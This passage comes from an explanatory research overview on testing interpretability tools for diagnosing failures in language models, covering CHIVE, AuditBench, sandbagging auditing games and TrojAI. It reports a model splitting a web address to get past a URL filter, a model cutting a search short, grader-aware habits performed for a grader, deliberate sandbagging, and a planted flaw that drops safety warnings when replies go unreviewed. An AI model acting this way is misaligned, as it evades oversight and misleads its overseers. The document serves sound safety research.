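Developers also use these tools when there is no known answer to check the findings against. For the system card (the report released with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used them to study whether the model recognised tests without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a larger effort, in which an AI investigator ran an NLA on transcripts that probes and other methods had flagged, looking for places where the NLA's descriptions conflicted with the model's stated reasoning.

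In one transcript, Mythos 5 was not allowed to access the internet directly. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and then it split a web address into fragments that a filter would not recognise. The NLA's descriptions included "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another transcript, Mythos 5 was supposed to search exhaustively but stopped after one query. The descriptions suggested that it thought it was running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left.

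Anyone who reads the command can see the trick with the web address, so the NLA is needed only for the claim that the model knew it was breaking a rule. The claim about tokens is easier to test. A researcher could change or remove the counter that shows how many tokens are left, run the task again and see whether the search lasts longer. Anthropic does not report such a test for this example. It warns that a description shows only an association with a concept, not that the model reasoned about the concept or acted on it.

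Anthropic studied in more depth "grader awareness", the model's apparent recognition during training that something would grade its work. Probes and the NLA identified it in broadly the same transcripts, but SAEs could not measure it. The researchers then steered a different version of Mythos 5 against grader awareness on coding tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell, which suggests that these habits were partly for the grader's benefit. However, rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use also reduced the habits while reducing grader awareness only modestly, so grader awareness is probably not their only cause.

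It is harder still to establish whether a model believes it is being tested. In its announcement of NLAs, Anthropic reports signs of this belief in Opus 4.6 on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, or steered the model towards or away from the belief, the NLA's readings generally changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of how artificial the prompt looks would have changed in the same way. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared NLAs, probes and direct questions to the model. The three measures were only weakly correlated, so they may measure different things or be unreliable.

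Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating NLA descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works for ordinary behaviour, which researchers can check in several ways, but not for hidden beliefs and goals, where researchers most need the tools and are least likely to have an independent check.

### Finding behaviour and testing its causes

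One way to judge such tools is to test them first on similar questions whose answers researchers can measure. Karvonen and colleagues designed CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to produce many of these questions. It is based on counterfactual simulatability, a standard for explanations that Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023. An explanation meets this standard to the extent that it helps someone predict how the model would respond to a different input. For example, someone told that misleading parameter names caused a coding error would predict that the error will disappear when the names are changed.

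CHIVE has four steps, which the misread code from Google's Gemma-3-27B illustrates.

1. *Sampling.* The target model answers each prompt 30 times. To evaluate the tools, Karvonen and colleagues used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One contained a function that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses.
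2. *Screening.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. If the rating is high enough and the behaviour occurs at least 30% of the time, Opus writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it. In this case the question was whether the response treats "max" as the top of the range. The question then stays fixed, so that the investigator cannot redefine the behaviour to suit a theory.
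3. *Investigating.* An agent based on the same model runs 10 to 15 counterfactual experiments, each with 30 new responses, and tests rival explanations as well as its favourite. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
4. *Verifying.* A judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the explanation from 1 to 10. Karvonen and colleagues average five such scores and keep investigations that reach at least 8.

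The investigation of Gemma's error included these edits:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

Renaming both parameters cut the number of responses with the error from 26 to 1. The other edits showed that the error depends mostly on the two names appearing together, that other names suggesting a range also cause it, and that the surrounding code has little effect. An investigation like this costs about $2 and does not use the model's internals.

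### From experiments to a test

To grade the tools, Karvonen and colleagues turn individual experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true.

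The gap between 15 and 50 is there because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. When both rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.5 × 0.5/30 + 0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 points. With a single cut-off at 30 points, luck would decide many of the labels.

The false claims are not easy to spot because they come from edits that the investigator thought might matter. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims that had vague mechanisms, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or rested on results that a second attempt did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model.

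A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In every condition except the baseline, it can also call one tool up to five times. Depending on the tool, it can ask an activation oracle about a chosen part of the transcript, or get NLA descriptions or the most active SAE features for each of up to 32 chosen tokens per call. The tool's uplift is the gain in AUROC over the baseline.

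### No uplift from any tool

None of the three tools improved on the transcript alone for either target model. Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the Gemma test with predictors from OpenAI and Google:

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
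| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The figures are AUROC scores. Most of the differences are tiny, but NLAs and SAEs made Gemini distinctly worse, so giving an agent one of these tools can hurt its performance.

Karvonen and colleagues tried hard to find a benefit, but none of their changes produced any uplift. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens, rewrote the prompts by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They also restored all the claims they had filtered out.

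The result was the same when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering. That reasoning is not always a good guide to the cause. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and gave the show's popularity as the reason. When CHIVE moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

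### Why the tools did not help

The predictor, Opus, did use the tools' output. In one conversation, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. Opus had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its answer if the user specified that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't, so Opus lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. The lower estimate was more accurate, because the edit made no difference.

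In another conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that changing the default would not matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

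Errors like this were common enough to cancel the gains. When the NLA changed Opus's answer, the new answer was usually "no effect". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that an edit changed, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check the NLA output for 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour. It found the causal link stated explicitly for three of them (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcript, instead of only those Opus had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but the predictor could already get most of that information from the transcript. Adding the hints to its estimate raised the AUROC by 0.001.

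The same kinds of tools had helped in some audits of planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to narrow training, which leaves traces that look out of place in an ordinary conversation. When the behaviour was not planted, the cause is often something that belongs in the conversation, such as the word "max". Finding "max" in the activations is then expected, and does not show whether the word caused the error.

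### Are the tools better at suggesting hypotheses?

A defender of the tools could object that this test measures the wrong ability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses, and they find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the Russian case without an NLA. CHIVE's test supplies the hypothesis, which then only has to be checked.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore checked whether the four NLA cases had needed a tool at all. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each. A judge then looked for the cause that the NLA paper had reported. The table gives the number of attempts, out of ten, that included it:

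| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignored calculator result | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

A researcher who had asked a chatbot for possible causes would probably have got a short list that included the right one. This weakens the claim that researchers needed the NLA to think of these causes, including the mismatched translations behind the Russian replies.

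The test is small, though, and somewhat favours the guessers. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have emphasised the details that mattered. Both models finished training before the NLA paper appeared, but another Anthropic team had published the finding about rhymes in 2025, so it may have been in their training data. A list of guesses also doesn't show which guess is right. The NLA might have saved time by making one explanation stand out, as it seems to have done with the Russian replies, but nobody has measured this.

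Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could usually produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the harder task is choosing between explanations, which is what their test measures. They still think the tools are useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for anything unusual, where there is no known behaviour to describe to a chatbot.

### Limits of the test

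The three tools in this test could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and similar methods because a predictor that could intervene would nearly be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the kind of evidence that made the persona features convincing. The result also does not cover methods that trace how a model's parts affect one another, such as attribution graphs.

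Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the edit. A second experiment provides some evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about the models' own behaviour. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus reading the transcript. On the unfiltered claims, they beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033, so it is possible to do at least slightly better than Opus there.

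This improvement probably did not come from the models' access to their own internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, and Llama then predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen itself did. Training the models to explain themselves in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they misled strong ones because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

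The test's most important restriction is that it includes only causes that an edit to the prompt can reveal. Anyone who can query the model could run the edit and would not need a prediction, so the test is only a stand-in for harder questions. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure as a bad sign for those questions, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did. The failure is a good reason to be cautious about the readings in system cards, but the test also favours reading the transcript, because the cause is usually there. No edit to the prompt could have uncovered the faulty translations behind the Russian replies, because they were in the training data.

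## Designing an evaluation that requires a tool to explain a failure

Every kind of test described so far favours some methods over others. Planted flaws can favour tools that pick up traces of narrow training, while experiments that edit a prompt favour anyone who reads the prompt carefully. An evaluation of a diagnostic tool should therefore include planted flaws, familiar failures such as hallucination and sycophancy, and unexpected behaviour found in ordinary use. Each needs its own score, because an average could hide that a tool works only on planted flaws.

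### Choosing flawed and healthy models

Testers first have to check that each model actually shows its intended flaw. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the *AuditBench* models based on Qwen3-14B, using two criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original Qwen did, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and the six that failed included the ones meant to flatter users and to favour Russia. A tool that detected no flaw in those models might therefore have been correct.

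Testers should train each flaw into models using several methods and make it appear equally often in each version, because the training method alone can change a tool's reading by a factor of about 20.

When nobody planted the failure, testers also need some behaviours that the model lacks, to check that a method doesn't respond to every fault they suggest. Kane and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot run any. Other researchers had discovered this with a large automated search for prompts, which found none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues then trained 5% of the adapter weights on examples of each behaviour. This produced 64% of the effect of unrestricted training for the false claims about code, and no effect for the other two behaviours.

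Many of the models should be healthy but trained similarly to the flawed ones. Otherwise a tool could succeed just by noticing that someone had trained the model. Kane and colleagues built five pairs of similarly trained models, each with one flawed and one healthy model. In one pair, the flawed model leaves out warnings about obvious dangers when told in its instructions that nobody will review its replies, while the healthy model always gives the warnings. When the researchers tried ten prompting attacks on all the models, the flawed and healthy ones gave bad replies at indistinguishable rates. Without the healthy models for comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken those replies for proof of a hidden flaw.

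*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The team could also give models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The investigators had 160 person-hours and could not retrain the models in the first phase. They accused all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but a game without benign models would not have revealed the three false accusations.

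A healthy model may also have real faults that are missing from the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks before planting their own, so an agent could report a genuine problem and get no credit. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme announced in 2019, had a similar difficulty with trojan detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that ordinary models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker may be able to exploit much like a planted trigger. Testers should therefore check each accusation by running the prompts on which it predicts a failure, and count it as a discovery if the failure appears, even if the fault is not in the answer key.

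### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Investigators should earn credit for correct predictions and successful repairs, regardless of how plausible their explanation sounds. "This model invents citations" only describes a symptom. A better diagnosis, which can be tested, would be that the model invents them when a user wants sources on AI safety. In Kane and colleagues' screening prompts, one user wants an AI safety paper for a book club and another wants an image processing paper for a photography club. If the diagnosis is right, the model should invent a citation only for the book club. Testers can run many such pairs and score each prediction against the measured result, as Karvonen and colleagues did with edited prompts.

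To test a repair, the testers apply the investigator's proposed change and measure the failure again, along with the model's other abilities. As a control, they also apply a random change of the same size.

A failed repair does not always mean that the diagnosis was wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units *A* and *B*, and its output is

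*Y* = *A* or *B*.

If a network can produce its output through either of two units, *A* or *B*, silencing one makes the other seem to be the whole explanation. To find out that both matter, a researcher has to force each unit to 1 while the input is 0, which changes the output in both cases. A model might likewise have two internal routes to an invented citation, so that silencing either one would leave the failure in place. Repair tests should therefore turn suspected causes on as well as off.

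*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, would also require researchers to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. In the example above, the assumption to test is that the network has no backup route.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation which meets scientific standards would be a way to evaluate models. A benchmark measures how often a model is right, but an accurate account of the model's mechanism could also show that it reached a right answer for a bad reason, or help researchers predict a failure before anyone has seen it.

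One example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine form of "doctor". Suppose that one neuron causes the masculine form, and that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or it might represent "male", in which case it may not be. Both explanations fit the training data, but testing the model on sentences about female doctors and male nurses can distinguish them.

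Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. In their ratings, attention fails all three and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fail on reproducibility. These ratings are judgements based on earlier studies, so they do not replace a direct test.

The proposal suggests a demanding task for such a test. Investigators with the tool would list prompts on which they expect an apparently sound model to fail, before anyone runs those prompts. Investigators without the tool would write a list of the same length, and the testers would run both lists on the model. The tool would provide uplift if the model failed on more of the prompts chosen with it.

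### Fixing the rules in advance

If researchers choose the pass mark after seeing the results, they can always find one that the tool meets. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that setting numerical pass marks before the analysis led to some of the project's most useful results, because the researchers could not quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

The rule also has to reward the right thing. TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which for a healthy model is

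−ln(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability the detector gives that the model has a trojan. A detector that wrongly puts this at 90% loses 2.3 points, and one that puts it at 99.9% loses 6.9, although both have made the same false accusation. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The programme eventually switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models. A small pilot can expose such problems before the main test begins.

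Teams could submit a detector to TrojAI about every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune it to the hidden test models. The organisers kept a further set of models to check for this. An evaluation of interpretability tools also needs such a set, especially if developers have tuned their tools on some of the flaws.

A tool's explanation can also depend on its settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much settings affect the search for a circuit, or set of internal connections, in GPT-2 small. The circuit was the one behind the model's ability to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code, and summarised each resulting circuit in a short statement about where the computation happens and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements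 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the computation happens in early layers, and the next most common was that it happens in late layers.

Some of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. But when Mahale compared circuits of the same size, looking only at whether they lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs still differed. Among random circuits, 38% of pairs differed, so the method does find something real. The study covers one small model and one task. Even so, fixing a single combination in advance would prevent researchers from choosing the most flattering result, but the diagnosis could still be wrong. It is safer to fix several reasonable combinations and report how much the diagnosis varies.

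Testers should also report every case, including those where the tool produced nothing. More than half of Mahale's combinations yielded no circuit, and one of the seven search methods crashed every time. Omitting these failures would have made the method look far more dependable.

### Blinding and the baseline

Investigators should not know which models are flawed, or how many. The person who marks their diagnoses should not know which investigators had the tool, because that could influence borderline decisions. Taylor and colleagues warn that several of their methods looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew the answers. They do not count this as strong evidence that the investigators could have won.

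The group without the tool should use the best alternative available. In *AuditBench*, a new white-box tool could beat ordinary chat and still do much worse than the best black-box tool. A developer would then be right to prefer the black-box tool. Both groups need the same time and computing budget. A separate comparison, in which both groups get the same inputs, can show whether the tool extracts information that the inputs alone do not provide.

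### A hypothetical trial

Suppose a company wants to know whether an SAE helps its investigators. One group works with the SAE and another without it, and each group examines 40 models, of which 10 invent citations, 10 defer to mistaken users and 20 are healthy. To get credit for finding a flaw, an investigator must predict whether the failure will occur on each of 20 new prompts, half of which produce it, and be right at least 16 times. Someone tossing a coin would pass about once in 170 attempts.

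| | Without the SAE | With the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| False alarms, out of 20 healthy models | 2 | 7 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.625 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed models diagnosed and the share of healthy models cleared. It is (8/20 + 18/20)/2 = 0.65 without the SAE and (12/20 + 13/20)/2 = 0.625 with it. Reporting only the flawed models diagnosed would show a 50% improvement, but balanced accuracy falls slightly because false alarms rise from 2 to 7.

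The SAE group found four more flaws but also raised five more false alarms, so whether it did better depends on how much weight the company gives to each. If the company considers a missed flaw twice as bad as a false alarm, the SAE group did better. The company therefore has to choose the weights before it sees the results.

The share of healthy models also affects how many accusations are correct. In this trial, 12 of the SAE group's 19 accusations were correct. If only one in ten of the company's models were flawed, the same rates would give 6 correct accusations and about 32 false ones for every 100 models. Without the SAE, there would be 4 correct accusations and 9 false ones.

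The trial is also too small to settle the question. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the 20-point gain in flaws found is

√(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.6 × 0.4/20) ≈ 0.155,

which gives a rough 95% interval from −10 to 50 points. The SAE might find many more flaws or somewhat fewer. The interval for the change in balanced accuracy runs from about −0.22 to 0.17, so the trial does not show that the SAE is harmful either.

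In a paired design, both groups examine the same 40 models, so neither group can get easier ones. Comparing the results model by model also shows whether the SAE helps testers find more flaws or only different ones. Suppose the SAE group found all eight flaws that the other group found, plus four more. If the SAE made no real difference, the chance that all four disagreements would favour the same group is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. If the SAE group instead found six flaws that the other group missed, but missed two that the other group found, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 29% on the same assumption. Pairing usually makes a trial more sensitive, but 20 flawed models are still too few here.

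With 80 flawed models per group and the same success rates, the unpaired interval would narrow to between 5 and 35 points. Each group would need nearly 100 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 60%. Having AI agents investigate each model many times would show how reliably they diagnose that model, but not whether the result holds for other models. The company would also learn less from ten models with the same citation flaw, planted in the same way, than from ten whose flaws have different causes.

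### Comparing the tool with a random version

The testers should also run the tool on a randomised model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. Researchers apply the method to the real network and to *B* random ones, and calculate

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1),

where *k* is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one. With 20 random networks the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test need not take much computing power.

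Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on randomised copies of it changes some familiar results. Probes for sentiment in film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names clearly beat the random versions in the last layers of the trained Pythia model, so the comparison can also confirm a real finding.

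When researchers screen thousands of neurons, they also have to correct for the number of comparisons. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) encourages statisticians to develop such corrections for circuits, as well as a measure of how much of a model's behaviour a proposed circuit explains.

In an audit, the testers could check whether an SAE's readings help investigators by replacing them with readings from a language model with random weights. The investigators would still chat with the real model, because a random one produces gibberish and they would recognise it immediately. If they do just as well as with the real readings, the information in those readings did not help them, and the SAE may only have prompted them to consider more possibilities.

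*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even a test of practical usefulness can mislead if it lacks such a control or a measure of uncertainty. It also distinguishes estimation error, which more data can reduce, from cases like units *A* and *B*, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data of the same kind will not resolve those cases, so researchers should report all the explanations that fit.

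### Tracing a failed diagnosis

In the hypothetical trial, the SAE group missed eight flaws. The company would want to know whether the SAE's features were poor, whether their descriptions were wrong, or whether the investigators misused good evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a visual system that helps a person distinguish bad features from bad descriptions. It has three stages:

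1. *Compare similar features.* The person reads passages that activate two features with similar directions. In one pair, the first feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated the other. Each description was accurate, but the SAE had split one pattern arbitrarily.
2. *Check the descriptions.* Three language models independently describe each remaining feature, and the descriptions receive automatic scores. The person compares the descriptions with the passages.
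3. *Find the source of the error.* If the descriptions do not fit, the person looks for a pattern that the language models missed, either in the wording or in the topic. If there is one, the description is at fault. If the passages have nothing in common, the feature is.

A classifier learns from a person's decisions about some features and labels the rest. Three experts each used the system for about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features. They classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and 43% to 46% as noise. If that is right, better descriptions would fix only a small part of the problem, and the developers would have to retrain the SAE to fix the rest.

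These percentages are rough because the classifier assigned nearly all the labels. Kim and colleagues checked 233 features against reference labels written by one of the researchers with help from a language model. On a combined accuracy measure, the experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The experts' sessions still caught 67% to 87% of the noisy features, compared with 10% for a rule based only on automatic scores. Hand inspection therefore seems worthwhile for the few features involved in a failed diagnosis, even if the totals for a whole SAE are unreliable.

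Kim and colleagues recommend reading the passages before the language models' descriptions. One expert who read the descriptions first later reversed three decisions.

*DECODE* does not test the investigator, but the company could do so by giving a new investigator a feature that is more active when the failure occurs, along with an accurate description written by a person. If the new investigator succeeds, the problem was probably in the original features or descriptions. If not, the investigator may have trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis, like the *AuditBench* agents that had a good clue about programming problems and still missed the cheating.

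### Does the test reward understanding?

A tool might win such a trial by flagging anything unusual, without explaining the failure. This is a serious concern when the flaws are planted. Reese and colleagues found that detecting trojans was significantly easier when all the models came from one source model, because investigators could look for odd changes from the original.

If the healthy models have harmless oddities, a tool that flags everything unusual will raise many false alarms. Scoring predictions helps more, because an investigator who notices something unusual about how a model handles citations still has to predict which requests will produce false citations. Some investigators will pass by finding a reliable pattern in the model's behaviour without knowing anything about its internal mechanism. They will have diagnosed what in the prompt causes the failure, but a claim about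 the mechanism would also require a successful internal repair.

### Does a benchmark narrow research?

Researchers who compete on a benchmark tend to improve whatever it measures. TrojAI's teams worked on improving their probabilities. Mahale cites work showing that people can inflate two common scores for explanations without changing the explanations or the model's predictions. A benchmark can also favour methods that suit one kind of model. In TrojAI, techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models.

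Using new flaws in each round, hidden models and several kinds of failure reduces these problems but does not remove them. A benchmark will always neglect tools whose value nobody has yet thought to measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, and the same exemption makes sense here. Researchers could publish an interesting feature without running a 40-model trial. They would need the trial only if they claimed that their tool helps people diagnose model failures.
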